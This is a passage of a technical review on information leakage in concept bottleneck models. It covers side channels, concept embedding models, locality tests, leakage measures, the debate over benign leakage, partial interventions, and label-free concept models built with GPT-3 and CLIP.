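Adding spare capacity did not solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers, with a label for whether at least two were positive. Each concept recorded whether one of the numbers was positive. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher output than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A label predictor given the true values of only two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. This is the theoretical value, because the label is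 equally likely to be positive or negative when those two concepts disagree. But a joint model with the same two concepts reached 0.999, and each of its two scores also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

They then gave the network an extra unit without a label, hoping it would learn the missing concept. It did so only in some training runs (its AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4), and it sometimes picked up information about the other two. Even a model given all three concepts still mixed them to some extent.

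Mahinpei and colleagues also tested *concept whitening*, a method that makes the dimensions of the encoder's output uncorrelated and aligns some of them with named concepts. They could still predict every concept from every dimension. Zero correlation rules out only linear relationships. For example, if *a* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and *b* = *a*², their correlation is zero, yet *a* completely determines *b*. Whitening also measures each concept by one summary number, while the label predictor receives a much larger representation.

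Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the leak from the crow and raven example, but it doesn't prevent every leak. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together still describe an image in some detail. They wanted to keep the graded scores for diagnosis, since a network that does much better with graded scores than with rounded ones probably has the wrong concepts. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues propose computing graded scores with Monte-Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off. They claim that these scores contain no leaked information.

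### Missing concepts and concepts predicted separately

Rounding usually lowers accuracy, and developers will keep using graded scores as long as it does. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez call a model *hard* if its label predictor accepts only 0s and 1s, and *soft* if it accepts probabilities. They found two reasons why hard models are usually less accurate.

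One is an incomplete concept set. If the concepts do not contain everything the photograph reveals about the label, a hard model cannot use the rest, while a soft one can smuggle it through. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score to measure this:

*C* = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*)

The numerator of *C* is the information the true concepts give about the label *y*, and the denominator is the information the concepts and the photograph give together. For the crows and ravens, *C* is 0/1 = 0. If the developers added the concept "wedge-shaped tail", which all the ravens and none of the crows had, *C* would rise to 1.

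Havasi and colleagues handle an incomplete concept set by adding a side channel with a few unnamed yes-or-no units. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel could undermine corrections, but this one is optional. A small extra network learns to predict the unnamed units from the named concepts, and its predictions replace the side channel when users need an output that the named concepts fully explain. Users can leave the side channel on if accuracy matters more. The difference between the two modes also gives an estimate of *C*. People may be able to identify what the unnamed units represent and add those concepts to the list.

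The other reason is that most encoders predict each concept separately. Suppose an animal is half hidden and equally likely to have fur or scales. If an encoder gives each concept a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent, it assigns 25% to the animal having both and 25% to it having neither, so half of its probability goes to combinations that don't occur. A soft model's label predictor can learn what this pair of scores means, but a hard model's label predictor never receives the scores.

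Havasi and colleagues make the encoder predict the concepts in sequence, each one using the photograph and all the earlier concepts:

*p*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ | *x*) = *p*(*c*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*c*₂ | *x*, *c*₁) × … × *p*(*c*ₖ | *x*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ₋₁)

If the encoder draws "fur" first, the probability of "scales" then drops to zero. The network draws several complete lists of concepts and averages the label predictor's outputs. With both changes, hard models reportedly compete with soft ones on accuracy and respond much better to corrections. However, the network is more complicated. It needs many draws per photograph and a special procedure for corrections, because a corrected concept should also affect earlier concepts in the sequence.

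### Scores that depend on the wrong part of the image

A concept score leaks when it contains information beyond its concept. Computing the score from the wrong evidence is a separate fault, and it can occur without leakage. For example, an encoder might infer a yellow bill from the water behind the bird, but if its score is always exactly 0 or 1, the score may leak nothing about the species. Leakage can also occur when the evidence is right, since an encoder that uses only the bill could still leak the species by encoding the exact shade of yellow in its score.

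In heat maps by Margeloiu and colleagues, the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg in either joint or independent models. They cautioned that the methods used to draw such maps may not suit concept models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps, in which the bird's eye was often important to scores for other parts.

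In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) altered images to test whether a concept's score depends only on the region that shows the concept, a property they call locality. They started with simple computer-drawn images in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so the encoder had no correlations between positions to exploit. For each concept, they then searched for the change elsewhere in the image that moved its score most. In networks with seven layers, such changes moved the average score by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the networks had classified every image correctly. Early stopping, penalties on large parameters and adversarial training did not fix this without reducing accuracy.

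The search could produce unrealistic images, so Raman and colleagues also tried blacking out parts of the image. The table shows how much a concept's score changed when they masked its own region and when they masked an unrelated concept's region. COCO is a dataset of everyday scenes in which each concept is the presence of an object, such as a bowl. Concept embedding models (CEMs) represent each concept as a vector instead of one number, and ProbCBMs represent it as a bell-shaped distribution of vectors.

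| Model | Shapes: own / unrelated region | CUB: own / unrelated region | COCO: own / unrelated region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept model | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| CEM | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

On the simple shapes, the ordinary model responded almost entirely to the right region, so the changes found by search made it look worse than it was. On birds, it hardly distinguished between the regions. For example, masking the tail did not change the predicted tail colour, apparently because the model predicted it from the head or body.

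Raman and colleagues call the two newer designs a "potential panacea" because the changes found by search moved their scores less and because the designs represent concepts more richly. The masking results do not support this. On birds and everyday scenes, the newer models' scores barely moved when masking removed the concept, and on the simple shapes, these models confused the regions far more than the ordinary model did. Saralajew and colleagues also interpret the small numbers as a sign that the scores are insensitive to their own evidence.

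A theorem by Raman and colleagues shows how little an encoder may need that evidence. Suppose that six other features each give a clue to the tail colour, that each clue is available in half of the photographs and is right at least 98% of the time, and that the clues occur independently of one another. An encoder could then predict the tail colour from those features alone with an error of at most

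0.02 + (1 − 0.5)⁶ = 0.036.

This is close to the concept error of about 3% that Koh and colleagues reported on birds, so such an error rate does not show that an encoder uses the tail. More varied training data help by breaking up these associations. When Raman and colleagues trained on half of the available combinations of concepts instead of a quarter, the scores depended much less on the other concepts in an image.

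### Measuring leakage

Because concept accuracy doesn't detect leakage, researchers have developed measures that do. Two of them compare the mutual information in the predicted scores with that in the true concepts:

concepts-task leakage = (*I*(*s*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)) / *H*(*y*)

interconcept leakage from *j* to *i* = (*I*(*s*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ)) / *H*(*c*ⱼ)

*H* is the entropy, the total uncertainty about a quantity in bits, so dividing by it expresses the result as a share of that uncertainty. Concepts-task leakage measures how much the scores reveal about the label beyond what the true concepts do. For the crows and ravens, it is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. Interconcept leakage measures how much one concept's score reveals about another concept. If a "black wings" score were 0.95 for birds with hooked bills and 0.85 for birds with straight ones, and the true features were unrelated,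 interconcept leakage would also be 1. Mahinpei and colleagues' model with a missing concept had both kinds of leakage.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces another measure based on information theory and tests it on synthetic data. All such measures must be estimated from a limited number of photographs, which is difficult when the scores are continuous or each concept has a vector. Exact mutual information also doesn't reflect how easily a network could use a difference. If crows scored 0.9500001 and ravens 0.9500002, the score would still carry 1 bit, although few label predictors would learn to use the difference.

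In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) use a measure called Irrelevant Concept Contribution, which captures how far a decision depends on concepts that are not relevant to it. They report that concept models can match the best accuracy on commonly used datasets using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the answer. That would make explanations easier to check, but the scores of relevant concepts can still leak information. Black wings are relevant to a crow, for example, so the measure would not detect that the exact score for black wings separates crows from ravens.

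The comparison with true concepts also fails on CUB, the most popular dataset, because the majority-vote labels that serve as the "true" concepts already determine the species. If the 200 species are equally common, *I*(*c*; *y*) and *H*(*y*) are both log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. The scores cannot contain more information about the species than that, so concepts-task leakage can never be above zero. For the same reason, the completeness score is 1, and rounding the scores to 0 or 1 need not remove any information about the species. A low leakage score on CUB could therefore result from the choice of labels, even if the concept scores do leak.

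Synthetic data avoid this problem because the researchers decide what the concepts reveal. *Measuring What Matters*, which reports that 72 of 123 papers on concept models since 2020 use CUB, introduces a benchmark of drawings of fictional robots. The researchers set a rule that makes each robot a "Glorp" or a "Drent", and the model receives only images and labels. The robots' feet are pointy or flat, with five subtypes of each. Suppose the rule depends only on the subtype, and three of the five pointy subtypes and two of the five flat ones belong to Glorps. If all subtypes are equally common, a network that uses only "pointy" or "flat" can be right at most 60% of the time, so any higher accuracy must come from information the named concept does not contain.

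Even a perfect measure of leakage through the concept scores can miss information that bypasses them. A network could score each concept as exactly 0 or 1 but predict the label directly from the image. The measure would then show no leakage, although the concepts might have no influence on the output. Concept embedding models (CEMs) come close to this, because people see one score per concept while the label predictor receives a vector for each.

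### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether information bypasses the concept scores by trying to reconstruct each network's outputs from those scores alone. They could not do this for concept embedding models (CEMs), because the missing information about the bird species was in the internal vectors. When they covered the part of the bird that a concept described, the CEM's score for that concept barely changed.

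They also asked how information about the species enters the scores themselves, since many concept models are more than 70% accurate and the crowdworkers' labels alone gave only 37.5%. To locate the source of the difference, they varied four features of the design:

| Feature | How it lets in information about the species |
|---|---|
| Large receptive field | A score for the bill can depend on the whole bird or the background |
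| Shared internal vector for all concepts | The encoder favours features that help with many concepts at once, so the scores rise and fall together |
| Scores that depend on a vector's length | The length can carry information besides the concept |
| Training on the species labels | The task loss rewards scores that reveal the species |

The encoder's receptive field affected leakage the most. With an ordinary ResNet-50 encoder, a separate classifier recovered the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. When Saralajew and colleagues limited the encoder to small patches of the photograph, this fell to 43%, close to the rate for the crowdworkers' labels. Training the network to predict the species as well raised the rate again and made the concepts less accurate. Much of the species information therefore reached the scores through evidence that no single patch contains, such as the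 bird's overall appearance.

A score can come from a small patch and still come from the wrong one, as when the patch-based model described earlier predicted wing colour from the head. Small patches at least let a person check for this error by looking at which patch produced the score.

Saralajew and colleagues point out that the label predictor learns what a "curved beak" score means from the scores the encoder gives it. If those scores actually track the species, the label predictor uses them as evidence of the species, so a person who examines the beak and corrects the score to 1 is supplying a different kind of information under the same name. They did not test corrections directly, but this mismatch would explain why accurate corrections sometimes make a network's answer worse.

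### Deriving concepts from prototypes

One proposed remedy combines concept models with prototype networks. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes a network that divides an image into parts and matches each part to one of a limited number of learned prototypes. An image decoder renders each prototype as a picture, a concept decoder lists its concepts, and the network assigns those concepts to the matching part. A developer can check whether each prototype's picture fits its list, such as "black, pointed wing", once per prototype instead of once per photograph.

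This design also limits leakage. If the network has eight prototypes for wings and always selects exactly one, the choice can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however detailed the photograph is. A crow and a raven with the same wing prototype would get identical wing scores. A network that spread its choice over several prototypes would lose this limit, because the exact proportions could carry extra information.

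The limit helps only if a prototype represents a part of the image, and the network needs a separate method to divide the image into parts. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the version for CUB skips this step and treats the whole photograph as one part. A prototype could then represent an entire species, and the concepts it passes on would be that species' majority-vote labels.

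## The argument over whether leakage is always a fault

An incomplete concept set limits the accuracy of any model that leaks nothing, as Havasi and colleagues found for hard models. Suppose a fourth invented species, the marsh finch, joins the other three, so that together they cover every combination of bill and eye-ring.

| | White eye-ring | No eye-ring |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow bill | Harbour finch | Reed finch |
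| Grey bill | Marsh finch | Hill finch |

All four species are equally common, and the developers have labelled only the bill's colour. Identifying the species takes 2 bits of information and the bill's true colour supplies only one, so a model without leakage can be right at most half the time. The missing bit, *I*(*y*; *x* | *c*), comes from the eye-ring, which is visible in the photograph but unlabelled.

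Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that most real concept sets are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. When he trained concept models on CUB with fewer concepts, the independently trained ones, which leak least, lost the most accuracy. He concludes that researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it.

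### Designs that let extra information through

A hybrid model passes both concept scores and unnamed units to the label predictor. An intervention replaces a concept score but leaves the unnamed units unchanged. If those units also encode the colour of the bill, the label predictor can keep using that information instead of the corrected score. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, found that corrections had little effect on the accuracy of hybrids. In the 2026 tests, corrections worked well in hybrids with few unnamed units but not in those with 500.

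In another side-channel design, the concepts and the side channel each produce a score for the label, and the network adds the two, so correcting a concept changes only the concepts' score. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) also describes a network that learns a set of logical rules and uses its side channel to choose which one to apply. Correcting a concept there changes the rule's inputs but not the choice of rule.

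Concept embedding models (CEMs) have no separate units for the extra information. For each concept *i*, the encoder computes two vectors from the photograph, *c*ᵢ⁺ for "present" and *c*ᵢ⁻ for "absent". A small scoring function turns the pair into a probability *p*ᵢ, which people read as the concept score. The label predictor receives the mixture

*ĉ*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ⁻.

An intervention sets *p*ᵢ to 1 or 0, so that the label predictor receives only one of the two vectors. Suppose the "yellow bill" vectors for a photograph of a harbour finch are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and the network wrongly gives a yellow bill a probability of 0.1. The label predictor receives (−1.6, 1) before the correction and (2, 1) after it. For a reed finch, the two vectors might be (2, −1) and (−2, −1), so the same correction gives (2, −1). The first number then indicates a yellow bill in both cases, while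 the second still separates the species. In an ordinary concept model, the label predictor would receive only the corrected score of 1 for both birds.

During training, CEMs replace a random quarter of the predicted probabilities with the true values, which teaches the label predictor to respond to corrections. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used only six concepts for a task with 256 classes, and the CEM was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. It also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary concept models. The researchers suggest that the wrong vector still contains useful information about the label. This information helps when an expert makes a mistake, but it could also outweigh a correction that is right.

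They also trained a CEM on 28 of the 112 bird concepts and used its vectors to predict the other 84. The predictions were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid, which they took as a sign that the CEM's vectors were more interpretable. But the result could equally count as a measurement of leakage, since vectors named after 28 concepts contained a good deal of information about 84 others.

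### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop CEMs, groups the objections to leakage into three. Critics say that it makes interventions unpredictable and models uninterpretable. They also call it unsafe, since the extra information may encourage shortcuts or become misleading on unfamiliar inputs. He accepts that leakage can be harmful, but claims that one form, which he calls benign, is compatible with both accuracy and useful corrections.

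He divides each concept's representation into a part that an intervention changes, *C̄*ᵢ, and a residual part that it leaves alone, *R*ᵢ. Benign leakage requires two conditions:

Sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

Localisation: *I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ)

*R* is all the residual parts together, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ is the representations of every concept except *i*, and *C*₋ᵢ is the true values of those concepts. Sufficiency means that the residual supplies what the named concepts lack, so for the four finches it must contain the eye-ring. Localisation means that what a concept reveals about the label is in the part that people can change. If the residual contained both the eye-ring and the bill, it would identify the species by itself. The bill score would then add 0 bits, although the true bill colour provides 1 bit, so localisation would fail.

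To encourage sufficiency, he adds a loss that measures the error after every named concept has its true value:

*L*int = average of *L*y(*f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y*)

If the label predictor is flexible enough and localisation holds, the lowest value this loss can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label given *C* and *R*:

*H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*).

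The data determine the first term on the right, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second, the sufficiency term.

Localisation is much harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. He reasons that once training supplies the true bill colour, the encoder gains nothing by storing it again among the unnamed units. He has some evidence for this hypothesis. He trained an ordinary network with no concept loss and overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values when computing *L*int. The units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, although nothing else in the training had connected the units to those concepts.

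### A leaky model with 22 concepts

For his main test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random 7 of the 28 groups of CUB concepts, or 22 concepts in total. He compared an independently trained model with a hybrid that had 500 unnamed units and used the additional loss. Both had linear label predictors.

| | Independent model | Leaky hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Species named correctly, without corrections (%) | 47.6 | 73.3 |
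| Accuracy of concept scores (AUC) | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The hybrid also improved when he corrected its concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected, so it must have used information that those concepts do not contain.

He then compared the two label predictors by listing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the predictors shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models trained from different starting values shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the additional loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He asks why researchers who call the independent model interpretable would not say the same of the hybrid.

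The results on corrections held up on four more tasks, with some adjustments. On SUN, a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 photographs per class, he randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training to stop the network from memorising photographs. On a set of animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, the additional loss made some ordinary concept models more accurate than independent ones, but those ordinary models became less accurate when he began correcting them. In those models, a correction overwrites the score that carries the leaked information.

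### Reading 22 named concepts beside 500 unnamed units

The test is a good answer to the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections, but it is less convincing on interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that the usual measures may not detect whether a model uses concepts as an expert would, and he offers the comparison of weights to fill that gap. But the concepts with the five largest weights can contribute only a small part of a species' score. Suppose five named concepts have weights of 2, the other 17 have weights of 0, and each of the 500 unnamed units has a weight of 0.1. If every concept and unit has the value 1, the named concepts add 10 to the score and the unnamed units add 50, even though the top five weights all belong to named concepts. The unnamed units also have no upper limit, while a concept score cannot exceed 1, so an unnamed unit with a small weight may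 still add a large amount to the score.

The nearly equal concept scores don't settle much either, because the test used the majority-vote labels, which a network can infer from the species.

A user of the hybrid can see which of the 22 concepts it detected, and can change a concept's score to see how the answer depends on it while the unnamed units stay fixed. But for at least a quarter of the test photographs, the hybrid identified the species correctly and the independent model did not. The unnamed units probably explain much of that difference, and the list of concepts doesn't show whether they responded to an unlabelled wing pattern or to the water behind the bird.

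Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if the concept set is incomplete. This confuses explaining the model's output with explaining the bird's species. A model that receives only the bill score will misname many harbour finches as reed finches, but "yellow bill" is the whole reason for its answer. The hybrid is right more often, but its concepts only partly explain its answers. His argument that a partial explanation is useful is stronger. For someone who would otherwise choose a black box, the hybrid provides 22 scores to check and correct.

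He calls the charge about shortcuts legitimate but doesn't answer it, saying only that shortcuts affect all neural networks, not just concept models. That is true, but one reason to build a concept model is to find shortcuts, and 500 unnamed units can easily encode one that never appears in the explanation.

### Measuring dependence on the side channel

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most claims that leakage harms interpretability are unfalsifiable, because critics rarely define interpretability. Debot and Marra had already proposed a testable definition. They run the network once as usual and once in "bottleneck mode", where the side channel's values no longer depend on the photograph. In the simplest version, these values come from the average distribution over the training data. The *sidechannel independence score* is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer.

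Espinosa Zarlenga did not report this score for his hybrid, but his figures suggest a limit. If the hybrid in bottleneck mode were no more accurate than the independent model, the two runs would disagree on at least 25.7% of the photographs, so the score would be at most 74%. Estimating the score also requires a fairly large test set. With 1,000 inputs, Debot and Marra's formula gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, not the 2 points they state.

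They tested several designs, including CEMs, on CelebA and on a task that asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. Networks trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit task, where the named concepts determine the sum and a flexible label predictor needs no side channel. Adding a penalty for differences between the two modes raised the scores, and developers could choose how much accuracy to give up by adjusting the penalty's strength.

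If the label predictor is simple, a side channel may be necessary even when the concept set is complete. Suppose the task is to say whether a finch has exactly one of two features, a yellow bill or an eye-ring. A linear label predictor cannot do this, because it would have to score both the reed and marsh finches above some threshold and both the harbour and hill finches below it, and in any weighted sum of the two features the two pairs have the same total score. The network can still solve the task by computing the combination in the encoder and sending it through the side channel. Keeping the label predictor simple enough for people to read may therefore make the network depend more on the side channel's unreadable units.

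The penalty can also make the weights easier to read. Debot and Marra trained a linear label predictor to decide whether a CelebA face was young. Many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed units when they trained it without the penalty. Adding the penalty gave large weights to concepts such as grey hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

They warn that a model can respond strongly to corrections and still get much of its information from the side channel, so the rising accuracy in Espinosa Zarlenga's test doesn't measure how much his hybrid relied on its unnamed units. Their own score, in turn, doesn't measure leakage through the concept scores. An ordinary jointly trained concept model, which has no side channel, would get 100% however much its concept scores leaked.

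### Correcting only some of the concepts

*L*int rewards accuracy only after all the concepts are correct, but few people will check 50 concepts in every photograph. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when only some of the concepts have been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so the paper partly tests his own proposal.

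They define the harm of a set of corrections as the average loss after making them minus the average loss before. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds. Their construction applies to the four finches. The bill is the only named concept, and a single unnamed unit is 1 if the *predicted* bill and the eye-ring differ (one present, the other absent) and 0 if they match. The label predictor combines this unit with the bill score to recover the eye-ring. The photograph below shows a harbour finch.

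| | Bill score | Unnamed unit | Eye-ring, as worked out | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill predicted correctly | 1 | 0 | Present | Harbour finch |
| Bill predicted wrongly | 0 | 1 | Present | Marsh finch |
| After correcting the bill | 1 | 1 | Absent | Reed finch |

The correction fixes the bill but makes the eye-ring wrong, because the unnamed unit still depends on the old bill score. If a mistake about the eye-ring matters more than one about the bill, the correction makes the output worse. If the bill prediction is wrong 1% of the time, the unnamed unit is only 0.08 bits short of full sufficiency.

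The harm can be "arbitrarily large" because the proof puts an arbitrarily large penalty on the eye-ring. The correction doesn't change the number of species named correctly, since the answer is wrong both before and after. Espinosa Zarlenga had also written that the two conditions could not guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's usefulness also depends on the label predictor. The proof gives a clear example of why a good representation is not enough.

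In experiments, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrids with 32 unnamed units on each of 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts, using the labels for individual photographs. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without an additional loss term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the test loss by 0.0198 on average. With *L*int, it lowered the test loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through at least one point where the loss was higher than with no corrections. Corrections did harm more often when the named concepts left more of the species information unexplained.

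They propose a further loss for this problem. During training, it takes a random set of corrections, adds one more, and penalises any resulting increase in the task loss:

*L*mono = average of max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

The penalty can change the unnamed units and the label predictor, but it cannot directly change the concept scores. Otherwise the network might reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately. Using both losses cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

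The 91.2% figure sounds worse than it is, because Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point. The largest increase among the partial corrections averaged 0.0054 with *L*int alone and 0.0004 with both losses. An increase of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 70% to about 69.6%. However, this is an average over all the test photographs, and a correction could raise the loss much more for a particular one. *L*int also made the concept scores slightly less accurate, which the 22-concept test had not shown. Their mean squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding the second loss brought it down only to 0.146.

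### Corrections on unfamiliar photographs

Interventions should be especially valuable when an image, such as a noisy X-ray, is poor but a person can still interpret it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that leaky models can fail in such cases. When they added noise to CUB photographs and corrected every concept, a CEM remained significantly less accurate than on clean photographs, while an ordinary concept model became equally accurate on both.

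The ordinary model recovers because each correction replaces a score with a fixed number. Once a person has corrected every concept, the output no longer depends on the photograph or its noise. In a CEM, a correction selects one of two vectors that the encoder computed from the noisy photograph, so the effects of the noise remain. The extra information that makes up for missing concepts on clean photographs therefore undermines corrections on noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*.

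Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and adds information from the photograph only to the extent that the network is certain about the concept:

*c*ᵢ± = fixed vector± + (1 − *H*(*p*ᵢ)) × *r*ᵢ±(*x*)

Here *r*ᵢ±(*x*) is the extra information, and *H*(*p*ᵢ) is the entropy of the concept's probability in bits. A probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1, which removes the extra information entirely. 71% of it remains at 0.95, and 92% at 0.99. The method depends on the network becoming less certain when an input is strange. They found that concept predictions are much less certain on noisy photographs, and after training they adjust the probabilities to reflect the network's real uncertainty better. If the network still gave "yellow bill" a probability of 0.99 on a badly distorted photograph, nearly all of the distorted information would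 reach the label predictor. They report that MixCEM was more accurate than strong competitors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without corrections.

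## Concept bottlenecks without human labels, in vision and in language models

The concept models described so far all need people to label the concepts in the training images. CUB has such labels, but most datasets don't, including ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labels with the outputs of two large pretrained models. This let them build a concept model for ImageNet in under a day on a single graphics processor. To their knowledge, it was the first concept model at that scale.

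### From class names to concept scores

The method uses a trained encoder without changing it. Oikarinen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For the invented harbour finch, the answers might include "yellow bill", "water" and "bird".

They then filtered the list, removing phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases that closely resembled a class name, near-duplicates, and concepts that hardly matched any training image. The class-name filter stops the model from using the concept "harbour finch" to explain the class "harbour finch". For CUB they asked only about important features and ended up with 211 concepts, compared with 4,505 for ImageNet.

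Concepts can already fail to match the photographs at this step, because GPT-3 lists what is typical of a class, whether or not a given image shows it. But if the network relies on the background, listing "water" as a concept lets a reader see this in the explanation. Koh and colleagues' concepts did not include the background.

CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, then replaces the human labellers. It turns an image and a phrase into vectors, and the dot product of these vectors measures how well the image and phrase match. CLIP represents the whole photograph with one vector, so its score for "yellow bill" may be high because the bird looks like a species with a yellow bill, even if the bill isn't visible.

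Next, a matrix *W*c turns the encoder's output *f*(*x*) into concept scores, *W*c*f*(*x*). Training makes each concept's scores follow CLIP's scores across the dataset. If *q* is the list of the new scores for one concept, with one entry per training image, and *p* is CLIP's list, training maximises

sim(*q*, *p*) = cos(*q̄*³, *p̄*³),

where the bar means that the list has been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cubing each entry gives the strongest matches the most influence, since a rescaled score of 3 becomes 27 while a score of 1 stays at 1. Oikarinen and colleagues dropped every concept whose similarity on separate validation images was below 0.45, a threshold they chose by hand. This filter checks only that the scores agree with CLIP. It can't detect a concept that CLIP itself gets wrong, and a similarity of 0.45 leaves plenty of room for the scores to depend on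 something else.

Finally, a linear label predictor is trained to predict the class from the concept scores. A penalty on its weights sets most of them to zero, leaving 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The concept scores don't change during this stage, as in sequential training, but they can still leak information.

The table compares the label-free models with ordinary networks and with ordinary networks whose last layer is equally sparse. The last three columns give accuracy in percent.

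| Dataset | Concepts | Label-free model | Ordinary network | Ordinary, sparse last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 128 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 824 | 65.1 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| CUB | 211 | 74.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 43.7 | 48.6 | 38.5 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 72.0 | 76.1 | 74.4 |

The concept models score 2.4 to 5.0 points lower than the ordinary networks, and they beat the sparse ones on three datasets. These are good results for models that needed no concept labels. However, the CUB encoder had already been trained to recognise the 200 species, so its output identified the species before anyone added concepts.

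### Classifying photographs with Roman law

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of concepts matters by replacing sensible concepts with random strings such as "gsankm", or with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. With these replacements, a concept model with only linear layers still classified more than 85% of the photographs correctly on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. A linear classifier applied directly to the encoder's output reached 91.3%.

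This is possible because CLIP turns any string into a vector, so even "gsankm" gets a score that varies from one photograph to the next. Suppose the encoder's output has just two numbers, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and an ordinary classifier scores the harbour finch as *f*₁ − *f*₂. Let two Roman-law concepts have the scores

magistrate = 2*f*₁ + *f*₂

emperors = *f*₁ + 2*f*₂.

Subtracting the second from the first gives *f*₁ − *f*₂, the same score as before. The label predictor needs only a weight of 1 for "magistrate" and −1 for "emperors", and the explanation would be that the bird is a harbour finch because it scores high on "magistrate" and low on "emperors".

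The general argument is just as short. Let the encoder's output have *d* numbers, and let *W* be any linear classifier that works on them. If at least *d* rows of *W*c are linearly independent, there is a matrix *W*c⁺ for which *W*c⁺*W*c is the identity matrix. A label predictor with the weights *W*F = *WW*c⁺ then gives

*W*F*W*c*f*(*x*) = *WW*c⁺*W*c*f*(*x*) = *Wf*(*x*).

This argument doesn't depend on what the concepts are. Random rows are almost always independent, so the main requirement is to have enough of them. Oikarinen and colleagues used 4,505 concepts, more than twice the 2,048 numbers that their ImageNet encoder outputs.

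Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept layer in such models is mathematically redundant, but this is too strong for the label-free model. *WW*c⁺ usually gives every concept a non-zero weight in every class, while Oikarinen and colleagues allowed about 30 non-zero weights per class. The argument does show that high accuracy is no evidence that the concept scores match their names. It doesn't prove that the concepts in a given model are meaningless, because accurate scores would drop out of the equation in the same way.

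As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues added a hidden layer to the concept encoder with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They write that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts. Accuracy on ImageNet100 was then 82.3% with GPT-3's concepts and roughly 25 points lower with random strings. Guessing would be right 1% of the time, so a model that is right more than half the time with random strings is still getting most of its information from somewhere other than the words.

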